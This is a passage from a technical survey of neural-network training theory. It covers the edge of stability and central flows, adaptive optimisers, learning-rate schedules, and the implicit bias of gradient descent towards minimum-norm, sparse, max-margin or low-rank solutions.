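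Another experiment shows that the step size holds the sharpness down. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a network at η = 2/200 until it reached the edge, then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only at the new edge, 300.

No one yet knows why the sharpness tends to rise during training, and the theories below take the tendency as given. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the sharpness rises less in wider networks, in shallower ones and on easier tasks, and it does not rise at all in the infinitely wide limit of the kernel regime. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it tends to drop near the end of training, because that loss flattens out once the classifier gives the right answers confidently.

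### Why the oscillations stay limited

A quadratic approximation to the loss predicts that training beyond the threshold will diverge. Real training avoids this because the curvature of the loss changes as the parameters change.

A made-up loss with three weights shows how:

L = ½yx² − ½y − z

This is a valley whose floor lies along x = 0. The curvature across the valley is y, so the valley narrows as y grows. The loss on the floor falls as y and z increase, so moving downhill along the floor leads to a narrower part of the valley, as in progressive sharpening.

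With η = 0.1, y rises by 0.05 per step along the floor. Once y passes 20, any small error in x flips sign at each step and grows. The gradient for y is ½x² − ½, so each step lowers y when |x| > 1. Once y drops below 20, the oscillation shrinks and y can rise again. Throughout, z increases by 0.1 per step, so the loss still falls in the long run.

Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee showed in 2023 that the same thing happens for losses in general. Suppose the weights are displaced by a distance x from a central point θ̄ along the steepest direction u. Then the gradient there is approximately

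∇L(θ̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xS(θ̄)u + ½x²∇S(θ̄)

The term xS(θ̄)u causes the jumps from side to side. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which the standard analysis leaves out. It contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley, and it points toward increasing sharpness. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, which reduces the sharpness. This effect is negligible while the oscillation is small, but it quadruples when the oscillation doubles.

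Damian, Nichani and Lee called this self-stabilisation. It explains why sharpness drops suddenly after each burst of oscillation. But the cycle is hard to follow in detail, especially when several directions reach the threshold together, since each oscillation then affects the curvature in all of them.

### The central flow

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) avoid this difficulty by averaging over the oscillations. They look for a smooth path, which they call the central flow, through the middle of the zigzag. The derivation is short when there is one unstable direction.

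1. Write the weights at step t as θ_t = θ̄_t + x_t u_t. The central point θ̄_t moves slowly, and x_t averages to zero over a few steps.
2. Average the gradient formula above. The term with x_t disappears, and x_t² becomes its average σ²:

   average of ∇L(θ_t) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + ½σ²∇S(θ̄)

3. Treat the motion of the centre as continuous, with one unit of time per step:

   dθ̄/dt = −η[∇L(θ̄) + ½σ²∇S(θ̄)]

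4. By the chain rule, the sharpness then changes at the rate

   dS/dt = −η∇S·∇L − ½ησ²‖∇S‖²

5. In experiments the sharpness stays near 2/η, so set this rate to zero and solve for σ²:

   σ² = −2∇S·∇L/‖∇S‖²

In the three-weight example, S is y, so the only nonzero entry of ∇S is a 1 for y. The gradient's entry for y on the valley floor is −½. The formula therefore gives σ² = 1, the value of x² at which the two forces on y balance.

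Substituting σ² into the equation for θ̄ removes the gradient's component along ∇S, so the centre follows the part of the downhill direction that leaves the sharpness unchanged. If going downhill would lower the sharpness, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. With several unstable directions, a matrix replaces σ², and finding it requires solving a small optimisation problem at each moment.

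This explains how the loss can rise so often and still fall over time. The loss never rises along the central flow, although it falls more slowly than it would under gradient flow from the same point. The loss measured during training is higher, by σ²/η on average, because the actual weights are up on the valley walls. In the three-weight example, this average difference is 10.

In this theory, the learning rate sets how fast the weights move along their path, and it also changes the path by keeping the weights out of regions with sharpness above 2/η. These experiments did not address whether avoiding those regions improves generalisation.

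### How well the central flow predicts training

The derivation is informal, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Cohen, Damian and colleagues ran gradient descent and the central flow from the same starting weights on six kinds of network, including a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a small sequence transformer. The image networks were trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the sequence models learned to sort short lists of numbers. In most cases the two sets of weights stayed close over thousands of steps, while gradient flow drifted away from gradient descent once training reached the edge of stability. The theory also predicted the average size of the oscillations along each unstable direction, though individual jumps looked erratic.

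The central flow matches gradient descent less closely as the learning rate rises, and at very large learning rates gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of training when the central flow does not. The match is also worse with cross-entropy, which most classifiers and language models use, than with squared error, and worse with ReLU than with smooth activations. But even with a close approximation to ReLU, the central flow predicted the overall loss curve well.

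Calculating a central flow requires third derivatives of the loss along the steepest directions, so it is practical only for small networks. Cohen, Damian and colleagues note that other researchers have seen the edge of stability on ImageNet and in machine translation, with no noticeable difference from small experiments. They expect the theory to hold there too.

### What RMSProp does at the edge

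Cohen, Damian and colleagues extended the theory to RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. They began with a simplified version that divides the whole gradient by √v, where v is a running average of its squared length. The step size is then η/√v, and training is unstable when ηS/√v exceeds 2. Oscillations now reduce the instability both by lowering S and by making the gradients larger, which raises v.

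At the edge of stability, ηS/√v stays near 2 on average, so the effective step size η/√v is about 2/S. This is the largest stable step size for the current sharpness S, and the optimiser reaches it without calculating the Hessian. At a given sharpness, it does not depend on the learning rate η. Raising η in this regime only strengthens the pressure towards low sharpness, which often slows training at first but leads to flatter regions where the step size 2/S is larger.

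To test this, Cohen, Damian and colleagues simulated a version of the flow that kept the step size at 2/S but had no pressure on the sharpness. It made faster progress at first but then fell behind, because it entered sharp regions where it could take only small steps.

Ordinary RMSProp has a separate v for each weight. Let P be the diagonal matrix with entries √v/η, which are the inverses of the individual step sizes. In experiments, after some time at the edge, P came close to the solution of this problem:

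minimise tr(P) + (1/η²)∇LᵀP⁻¹∇L, subject to 2P − H having no negative eigenvalue

The constraint keeps every direction stable. Minimising tr(P) makes the step sizes as large as possible, as measured by their harmonic mean. The other term works against this and slows training, because it penalises ∇LᵀP⁻¹∇L, the speed at which the loss falls. This term matters less as η grows. In simulations, removing it gave better step sizes than RMSProp's, which suggests a way to improve the algorithm.

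This result gives some support to the idea that Adam does well because it copes with uneven curvature. Adam uses only gradients, but at the edge of stability the gradients contain large oscillating parts whose size depends on the Hessian. The analysis covers full-batch training without momentum, so it applies only loosely to how developers use Adam.

### The squared-gradient penalty

An older explanation of how step size affects the path does not involve oscillations. David Barrett and Benoit Dherin argued in 2021 that gradient descent follows the gradient flow of a slightly different loss:

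L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖²

This extra term is the full-batch counterpart of the penalty on disagreement between batches that Geiping and colleagues used in their experiments. It corrects for each step moving in a straight line while the gradient changes along the way.

On the parabola, the penalised flow approximates gradient descent well when ηS is small but not when it is large. When ηS = 0.1, one step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.9. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies x by e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905, and the penalised flow multiplies it by e^(−0.105) ≈ 0.900. When ηS = 2.5, gradient descent multiplies x by −1.5, so it jumps across the minimum and diverges. A smooth flow cannot cross the minimum, and the penalised flow instead converges rapidly, multiplying x by 0.004.

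Cohen, Damian and colleagues compared gradient descent on a convolutional network with gradient flow, both with and without the penalty. Before the edge of stability, plain gradient flow was already a good approximation, and the penalty improved it slightly. At the edge, both flows moved far from the weights that gradient descent produced, while the central flow stayed close. Most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow therefore came from the oscillations, which the penalty does not account for. The team adds that the penalty may matter more with momentum, which other researchers have found to strengthen it.

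Their analysis also raises a doubt about experiments that add such a penalty on purpose. If L is a parabola with sharpness S, gradient descent on L + (τ/4)‖∇L‖² with step size η becomes unstable when ηS + ½ητS² exceeds 2. With η = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, the penalty lowers the sharpness threshold from 200 to about 78, and in a real network the sharpness levelled off near 78. So an explicit penalty also forces training into flatter regions. Cohen, Damian and colleagues suspect that this is why the penalty improved accuracy in the full-batch experiments of Geiping and colleagues, but did not test the effect on accuracy.

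### Models that keep the oscillation

Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, the central flow holds it at exactly that value. In real training, the sharpness first overshoots this threshold and then swings around it. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) describes these swings with equations for the centre θ̄, direction u and size x of the parameters' oscillation.

dθ̄/dt = −½[∇L(θ̄ + xu) + ∇L(θ̄ − xu)]

dx/dt = (S(θ̄) − 2/η)x

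In this model, one gradient step takes η units of time. The centre moves along the average of the gradients on the two sides of the valley. The oscillation grows when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrinks when it is below. A third equation turns u towards the steepest direction. The equations do not fix the sharpness at 2/η, so its return to that value is a prediction of the model. Simulating one step takes about three times as much computation as a step of gradient descent, but far less than the central flow. On a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the model reproduced the overshoot and the loss spikes at the start of the edge regime.

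Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, explain how such models fit together. Training at the edge has three time scales:

- The weights switch sides of the valley at every step.
- The size of the oscillation rises and falls over many steps.
- The centre drifts more slowly still.

Their own model, rod flow, averages out only the switching and keeps the rise and fall. The central flow averages out both. Marion criticised the original rod flow for missing the self-stabilisation at the start of the edge regime. Regis and Chewi have since corrected an error in the model, so it now follows the weights through this phase.

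They also derived central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW, which Cohen, Damian and colleagues had not covered. In small networks, these tracked the real weights better than a flow without oscillations. All of these models assume full-batch training.

### Random batches

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that under SGD, which uses random batches, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, and no formula predicts its level from the learning rate and batch size. Larger learning rates still tend to lower the sharpness, and so do smaller batches.

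Oscillations probably play a part here too. When Stanisław Jastrzębski and others ran SGD without any movement along the steepest direction, the sharpness rose more than usual. The third-order term predicts this, since without that movement nothing pushes the sharpness down. Batch noise also moves the weights back and forth across steep valleys, which would explain why smaller batches have a stronger effect.

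SGD also seems to have its own form of the edge of stability. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues checked whether a single SGD step would raise or lower the full training loss, on average over random batches. At the learning rate and batch size in use, a step sometimes raised the loss and sometimes lowered it, whereas a smaller step or a larger batch would have lowered it consistently. Training therefore seems to drift to regions where the current learning rate and batch size are only just stable, although sharpness alone no longer determines the limit.

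Researchers have since proposed stability conditions for SGD with and without momentum. But there is still no central flow for random batches, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues are unsure whether a single smooth path exists for the weights to oscillate around.

### Warm-up, decay and loss spikes

The learning rate usually changes during training. Most schedules start with a warm-up, which raises it from near zero to its peak over the first T₁ steps, for example as η_t = η_max·t/T₁, and later lower it in a decay phase. Cosine decay over T₂ steps uses η_t = ½η_max(1 + cos(πt/T₂)), with t counted from the start of the decay. Other schedules hold the rate constant for most of the run and then lower it linearly. The theory gives plausible reasons for both warm-up and decay, but the experiments behind it used small networks and full batches, so applying these reasons to large language models is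 an extrapolation.

A new network can be too sharp for the peak learning rate. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that with adaptive optimisers, the scaled sharpness was sometimes far above its limit of 2 at the start, but fell below it within a few steps. Starting suddenly at full step size depends on a catapult into a flatter region, and can also end in divergence. Warm-up starts with a high sharpness threshold and lowers it gradually, which gives small oscillations time to bring the sharpness down. A simplified version of RMSProp also creates its own warm-up, because its gradients generally shrink before it reaches the edge of stability, so v falls and the step size η/√v grows.

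Lowering the learning rate has a fast effect and a slow one. In the experiment that cut η from 2/200 to 2/300, a direction with curvature 200 was at the limit of stability before the cut. After the cut, each step multiplies the oscillation in that direction by −1/3, so less than half a per cent of it remains after five steps. The loss falls quickly as the weights move from the valley walls towards the floor. The slow effect is that the sharpness rises towards its new limit over the following steps, and training can enter regions that were unstable at the larger step size.

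At a high learning rate, the measured loss includes an extra amount from oscillation and batch noise, which can hide progress along the valley floor. This effect may explain why unfinished runs are hard to judge. It fits Hoffer and colleagues' finding that extra steps at a high learning rate helped only after the rate had dropped. It could also be why Wen and colleagues (2025) saw the loss curves of different optimisers cross as the learning rate fell. A running average of the weights cancels much of the oscillation, so engineers can use it to estimate the loss on the valley floor without lowering the rate.

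Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that continually adjusting the step size to 1/S, where S is the measured sharpness, did much worse than keeping it fixed at 1/S₀, where S₀ is the sharpness at the start. Classical advice favours 1/S, which lowers the loss at every step on a quadratic. But as the network got sharper, this rule kept shrinking the steps, while the fixed step size kept the sharpness from rising so far. The fixed step size often raised the loss, but the benefit of longer steps outweighed these increases.

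This process can also cause sudden spikes in the loss. When the sharpness first crosses the threshold, the oscillation is still tiny. If the sharpness is 1% above the threshold, the oscillation grows by only about 2% per step and takes some 580 steps to grow 100,000-fold. The sharpness can keep rising during that time, so the oscillation is violent by the time it is large enough to matter. Marion reports two remedies in a training method based on his equations: moving the centre in smaller steps, or starting with a larger oscillation so that the correction begins sooner.

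Adaptive optimisers have another source of loss spikes. Their scaled sharpness rises when the loss curves more sharply, but also when the gradients shrink, because v then falls and the steps get longer. Zhiwei Bai and others argued in 2025 that this second effect triggers loss spikes in Adam. Other spikes remain unexplained. In full-batch runs with cross-entropy loss, Cohen, Damian and colleagues saw large spikes every few hundred steps, especially late in training, and could not explain why they were more common with that loss.

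## Which solution gradient descent picks when many fit the data

A large step size rules out the sharpest solutions, but an overparameterised model usually has infinitely many others that fit the training data perfectly. Which one training reaches also depends on the optimiser, the architecture and the starting point. A linear model with a single training example is enough to show this. The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the example has input (1, 2) and label 5, so every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it. Three methods that start at or near zero and take small steps end at different solutions:

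| Method | Weights reached | Euclidean norm | Sum of absolute values | Largest entry | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | **2.24** | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | 2.36 | 3.33 | **1.67** | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent on a diagonal network | (0, 2.5) | 2.50 | **2.50** | 2.50 | 0 |

Sign descent is a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. The two-layer diagonal network computes the same kind of linear function but builds each weight from two trainable numbers, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². The bold figures are the lowest that any solution can have. Each method has minimised a different measure of size, although the loss contains no term for size, and this effect is called implicit bias.

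The three models agree on the training example but disagree on the new input (1, 0), and the training data doesn't determine which prediction is right. The diagonal network's prediction is right if the first input has no influence on the label, while sign descent's is right if both inputs matter equally. An implicit bias improves generalisation only when it suits the process that produced the data.

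### The minimum-norm solution

The result for gradient descent has a short proof. The gradient of ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² is the prediction error times the input (1, 2). Every step therefore moves the weights along the direction (1, 2), and a path that starts at zero can meet the line of solutions only at (1, 2). The same argument works for any number of examples:

1. The gradient of the squared error is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero, they are always such a sum.
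2. Any other perfect solution has the form w + v, where v gives an output of zero on every training input. This makes v perpendicular to all the inputs, and so to w.
3. By Pythagoras, ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², which is larger than ‖w‖² unless v is zero.

From any other starting point, gradient descent converges to the solution nearest to it. Starting at (1, 0), for example, it ends at (1.8, 1.6). Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that momentum and random batches do not change the result, because their updates are still weighted sums of the inputs.

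Sign descent has no equally general rule for regression. With one equation, the sign of each weight's gradient stays the same until the model fits. With several equations, the signs can change, and the largest final weight in absolute value may be larger than it needs to be to fit the data.

### Double descent

The minimum-norm solution helps explain double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gets more parameters. Test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example.

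Suppose two training examples have labels 1 and 2, and the model uses two features with values (1, 1) on the first example and (1, 1.1) on the second. The only perfect fit is w = (−9, 10), with norm 13.5. The weights are large and opposite because the features are nearly identical but the model must produce such different outputs. Adding a third feature, with value −1 on the first example and 1 on the second, allows infinitely many perfect fits. The one with the smallest norm is about (0.70, 0.76, 0.46), with norm 1.13. An extra feature can never raise the minimum norm, because giving it a weight of zero recovers the old solution.

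Large weights also amplify noise in the labels. For n examples with p independent Gaussian features of variance 1, label noise of variance σ² adds σ²p/(n − p − 1) to the expected test error below the threshold (p < n) and σ²n/(p − n − 1) above it (p > n). With 100 examples, the added error is about σ² for 50 features, 98σ² for 98, 100σ² for 102 and 0.1σ² for 1,101.

Mikhail Belkin and others, who named double descent in 2019, observed it in a linear model trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. The model's inputs were random Fourier features, which are fixed random wave functions of the pixels. When several sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, they chose the one with the smallest norm. As they added features, test error and the norm of the weights both peaked at about 10,000 features and then fell.

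Lower noise does not guarantee lower total error. In the Gaussian model, the minimum-norm fit also shrinks the true weights to n/p of their size on average, which is 9% for 100 examples and 1,101 features. More features help when they reduce noise enough, or carry enough information, to outweigh this loss. For deep networks, Vardi (2022) describes the link between double descent and implicit bias as a belief in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, since no one knows exactly which measure of complexity training minimises.

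### How the starting scale changes the solution

The diagonal network computes a linear function too, but gradient descent now acts on u and v instead of on w. The effect is easy to calculate for gradient flow on the opening example when all four numbers start at α:

1. Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ. By the chain rule, uᵢ changes at the rate −2uᵢgᵢ and vᵢ at the rate 2vᵢgᵢ, so one grows exponentially while the other shrinks.
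2. This gives wᵢ = 2α² sinh(sᵢ), where sᵢ is −4 times the total of gᵢ over time.
3. The gradient with respect to w is always a multiple of (1, 2), so s₂ = 2s₁.

If α is large, the sᵢ stay small, so sinh(sᵢ) ≈ sᵢ and the weights keep the proportions (1, 2), as in ordinary gradient descent. If α is tiny, the sᵢ must become large before the weights noticeably affect the output. Then w₂ grows like e^(2s₁) and w₁ only like e^(s₁), so w₂ fits the label while w₁ is still negligible.

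| Starting value α | Final w₁ | Final w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.49 |

The function that the network computes at the start is zero in every row, because u and v cancel. Only the hidden scale differs.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved the general result for any number of inputs and examples. If gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, that fit minimises

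Q_α(w) = α² Σᵢ q(wᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

among all perfect fits. When α is large, q(z) is close to z²/4, so Q_α measures the sum of squares. When α is tiny, Q_α is nearly proportional to the sum of absolute values, the L1 norm, which favours sparse solutions with many zeros. The proof is the span argument again. The derivative of Q_α with respect to wᵢ is sᵢ, and s is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, which is exactly the condition for a minimum. Min and colleagues extend this to any model in which some transformed version of the weights moves only within the span of the data, but they say that only very specific network structures have this property.

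The large-α end is the kernel regime from the theory of wide networks, and the small-α end is often called the rich regime. Woodworth and colleagues show that when the target depends on only r of d inputs, the L1 solution generalises well from on the order of r log d examples, whereas the Euclidean solution requires on the order of d, even though both fit the training data perfectly.

Getting close to the sparsest solution can require a very small α. Woodworth and colleagues guarantee a nearly smallest Euclidean norm once α is moderately large, but their guarantee for the L1 norm requires α to be exponentially small. If the input in the opening example is changed from (1, 2) to (1, 1.1), the sparsest solution is (0, 4.55), but α = 0.01 leads to (1.30, 3.36). Getting w₁ below 0.1 requires an α of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Training takes longer when α is this small, so practical runs may be far from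 the sparse limit.

The initial balance between layers also matters. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) studies diagonal networks with separate weights in each layer, and describes this imbalance by a number s between −1 and 1, where 0 means equal layers. It finds that the quantity α(1 + s²)/(1 − s²) controls the change between regimes, so at s = 0.9 the network behaves as if its starting scale α were about 9.5 times larger. In the reported experiment, test error was lowest with balanced layers.

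These proofs use gradient flow. In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) extend the analysis to finite steps, with full or random batches and any number of layers. They prove that the weights converge and relate the limit to a weighted L1 norm. Finite steps act like a change in the starting values that depends on the whole training path, with an error bound proportional to the step size. An earlier result required exponentially small steps.

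### Classification and the largest margin

Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the model's output times the label (+1 or −1). If the data are linearly separable, meaning some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, no finite weights minimise the loss. Scaling up the weights of such a rule always lowers the loss, so the weights grow forever and only their direction can converge.

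Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction is the one with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example. The theorem covers linear classifiers without an intercept, separable data, any starting point, a constant step size below the stability limit and smooth losses that decay exponentially, such as the logistic loss. After t steps,

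w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector with an output of at least 1 in the right direction on every example, and ρ(t) grows at most like log log t. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, computes ŵ directly.

This happens because the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient. Suppose the weights have length 10 and two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. Their contributions to the gradient are roughly proportional to e^(−10) and e^(−20), so the nearer example counts about 22,000 times as much. As the weights grow, each update becomes a sum of only the nearest examples, with positive coefficients. These sums eventually outweigh the starting weights. A separating vector that is such a sum of its own nearest examples satisfies the conditions for the largest margin.

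Convergence is extremely slow. The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction generally falls only like 1/log t, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using SGD with momentum and no explicit regularisation:

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
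|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. Larger weights make the network more confident, which raises the loss on the images it still gets wrong. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have produced a worse classifier. However, the last 3,600 epochs lowered the error by only 0.2 points, so most of the improvement came before the network had fitted every image.

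A linear classifier can generalise well even if gradient descent stops long before reaching its limit. Vardi cites a proof by Ohad Shamir that the margin is already large enough on most of the examples by then.

The solution also depends on how quickly the loss decays. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to the largest-margin solution for many losses that decay faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with heavier tails. For the exponential loss, they found that increasing the step size as the gradient vanishes improves the convergence rate from 1/log t to log(t)/√t.

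### Margins in deeper networks

A network is homogeneous of order k if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^k. ReLU networks without biases or skip connections have this property, with k equal to the number of layers. Their margin can grow simply because the weights grow, so theorists divide it by ‖θ‖^k to get the normalised margin.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, assume that the network is homogeneous, that the loss has an exponential tail, and that training reaches a loss low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls, and it approaches the true normalised margin as training continues.

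To prove this, they split the motion of the weights into a part that lengthens them and a part that turns them. Lengthening alone does not lower the smoothed margin, and turning raises it, because gradient flow turns towards lower loss. The margin has an upper limit, so there must be moments when the turning almost stops. At such moments the weights nearly satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for this problem:

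minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to yᵢf_θ(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

The KKT conditions are the counterpart of a zero gradient for problems with constraints. Satisfying them guarantees the largest margin for linear classifiers but not for deep networks, where Vardi notes that a point that satisfies them may not even be a local optimum. The result for ReLU networks also assumes gradient flow, since Lyu and Li's proof for discrete steps covers only smooth networks.

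The process was slow in their experiments. A convolutional network trained on MNIST at a constant learning rate had a normalised margin of about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell increased the margin to about 0.0012, but by then the training loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

Minimising the norm of a network's weights can minimise a different measure of size for the function it computes. In the diagonal network, the smallest u² + v² that produces a given w is |w|, so minimising the norm of u and v minimises the L1 norm of w. With k diagonal layers, the corresponding quantity is the sum of |wᵢ|^(2/k), which favours sparsity even more strongly when k > 2. A fully connected linear network, however, converges to the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin at any depth, provided its loss goes to zero. Whether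 depth favours sparsity therefore depends on how the layers connect.

In classification, the starting scale has no effect on these limits because infinitely long training reaches the rich bias from any scale. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) reconciles this with the kernel regime by showing that if training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as 10⁻¹⁰, a large enough starting scale still gives the kernel solution.

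### Low-rank matrices

Many problems involve recovering a whole matrix from partial information, such as filling in a table of film ratings when most entries are missing. A two-layer linear network represents the matrix as a product W = W₂W₁. When W₁ and W₂ start small, gradient descent tends to find low-rank solutions, which have few nonzero singular values.

In 2017, Suriya Gunasekar and others conjectured that gradient flow from an infinitesimal start finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. The conjecture is the matrix version of the L1 result. They proved it for the special case in which the measurement matrices commute. Later work found evidence for and against it, and Zhiyuan Li and others showed that it does not hold in general.

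Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen argued that no norm can describe the bias. A 2 × 2 matrix W shows why. Suppose the data fix both off-diagonal entries at 1 and the bottom-right entry at 0, but leave the top-left entry, a, free. The nuclear norm of W is √(a² + 4), which is smallest at a = 0. But if W is the product of two factors that both start at a small multiple of the identity matrix, its determinant starts positive and stays positive under gradient flow. So a times the bottom-right entry must stay above the product of the off-diagonal entries. If the loss goes to zero, that product approaches 1 while the bottom-right entry approaches 0, so a must grow without limit.

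Every norm of W then goes to infinity, yet the matrix gets closer to rank one. At a = 10, for example, its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1. Razin and Cohen conjectured that gradient descent minimises rank instead of a norm. Li and others found theoretical and experimental support for a related idea, that gradient flow from an infinitesimal start behaves like an algorithm that begins with rank one and raises the rank only when necessary. Both accounts predict low rank, but neither gives a formula for the final matrix comparable to Q_α.

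### What changes with the optimiser

In a follow-up to the max-margin theorem, Gunasekar and others proved that on separable data with the exponential loss, the norm, or measure of length, that defines an optimiser's steepest step also determines which classifier it converges to. Sign descent maximises the margin relative to the largest absolute weight, while gradient descent maximises it relative to the Euclidean norm of the weights.

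On a small artificial data set, Soudry and colleagues found that gradient descent converged towards the largest Euclidean margin, with or without momentum, but Adam did not, even after 2 million epochs. Adam's eventual solution depends on ε, the tiny constant in its denominator. With ε = 0, Adam keeps taking steps of roughly constant size however small the gradients become, and Chenyang Zhang and others proved in 2024 that it then approaches the same limit as sign descent. With a positive ε, the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε, so Adam divides them all by nearly the same number and acts like gradient descent. Bohan Wang and others proved a result of this kind for RMSProp in 2021. With the usual ε of about 10⁻⁸, real training probably stops long before the gradients become that small.

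Spectral descent is an idealised version of Muon with exact orthogonalisation, full batches and no momentum. Chen Fan and others showed in 2025 that it maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm, but several classifiers can share that maximum. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) works out which of them spectral descent reaches in a model of memorisation, and whether that classifier generalises.

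Each input in the model is a matrix that contains a weak signal shared by its class and a random "shortcut" unique to that example. Some training labels are wrong, and a linear classifier can fit them only by memorising shortcuts, which are useless on new inputs. In the "collapsed" version, all shortcuts share one singular direction, as if each image had a single altered pixel, always in the same column. In the "dispersed" version, the directions vary freely.

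Braun and colleagues ran both methods on 100 examples, each with a 45% chance of a wrong label, and measured accuracy on new inputs with correct labels. With collapsed shortcuts, spectral descent had almost perfect accuracy and gradient descent was close to chance. With dispersed shortcuts, gradient descent did substantially better than spectral descent. Both methods fitted the training labels after one step, so the difference must have come from which solution each method reached.

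The result follows from giving every singular direction equal weight. Collapsed shortcuts occupy one direction, so the signal can receive as much weight as all the memorised material together. Dispersed shortcuts occupy 100 directions, each with full weight. With this experiment's settings, the formulas of Braun and colleagues give the signal a final weight of 1 in the collapsed case and about 0.003 in the dispersed case. If the shortcuts are exactly perpendicular to one another, the signal's final weight is zero.

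Braun and colleagues also proved that a single spectral step can fit all the corrupted labels and still generalise well, whereas further training converges to a worse direction. Long training therefore does not always improve a classifier that already fits its data, although the CIFAR-10 results might suggest that it does. They designed the model to make the two optimisers behave differently, and it omits momentum, random batches and multiple layers, so it does not show whether Muon generalises better or worse than other optimisers in real networks.

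### How far the theorems reach

The minimum-norm rule for regression can fail even for a single ReLU. In 2021, Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir used an example with three training points in three dimensions to show that no norm-like function of the final weights describes which solution gradient flow reaches. They also proved that this solution is at most twice as far from the starting point as the nearest solution that fits the data. Etienne Boursier and others found that the minimum-norm rule does hold when all inputs are perpendicular to each other.

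Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied the intermediate case of random, very high-dimensional inputs, which are almost perpendicular to each other. For networks with one or two ReLU neurons trained with small but finite steps, they proved that the final weights lie at a distance of order √(n/V) from the minimum-norm solution, where V is the total variance of the inputs. The two differ because an example has no effect on a ReLU neuron that is inactive on it, so the data also determine which examples each neuron has to fit.

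When Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as very close, they mean in absolute distance. With labels of ordinary size, the minimum-norm weights also have length of order √(n/V), so the relative difference need not be small. The theorem allows arbitrary labels, and nearly perpendicular examples carry little information about one another. The theorem therefore describes which solution training selects without showing whether that solution predicts well.

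These theorems do not cover most networks in use. Skip connections and most bias terms break homogeneity, and Vardi describes the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks as poorly understood. Lyu and Li also saw the normalised margin rise in a network with biases, but had no proof for that case. Many of the results require the network to fit its training data perfectly and train for a very long time, while language models usually train on most of their data only once. Weight decay and the stability limit on the step size also affect which solution training reaches. Even where training provably reaches the largest margin, Vardi says it is unclear whether known margin-based bounds on test error are tight enough to explain the performance of real networks.

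Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure the bias instead of deriving it. They assume that the weights at the end of training minimise the loss plus some unknown penalty. At such a minimum the two gradients cancel, so the penalty's gradient is the negative of the loss gradient, which they can measure, and a regression can estimate the penalty's strength. The method recovered penalties they had deliberately added, as well as the known effect of early stopping in linear regression, which resembles a penalty on squared weights. They also used it to estimate a similar effect of dropout, which switches off random units during training, in deep nonlinear networks. The researchers have to choose the form of the penalty in advance. A close match between the gradients does not prove that the penalty would reproduce the same model,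 so they also retrain the network with the estimated penalty in place of the original technique.

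## Flat minima, volume, and whether generalisation depends on the optimiser

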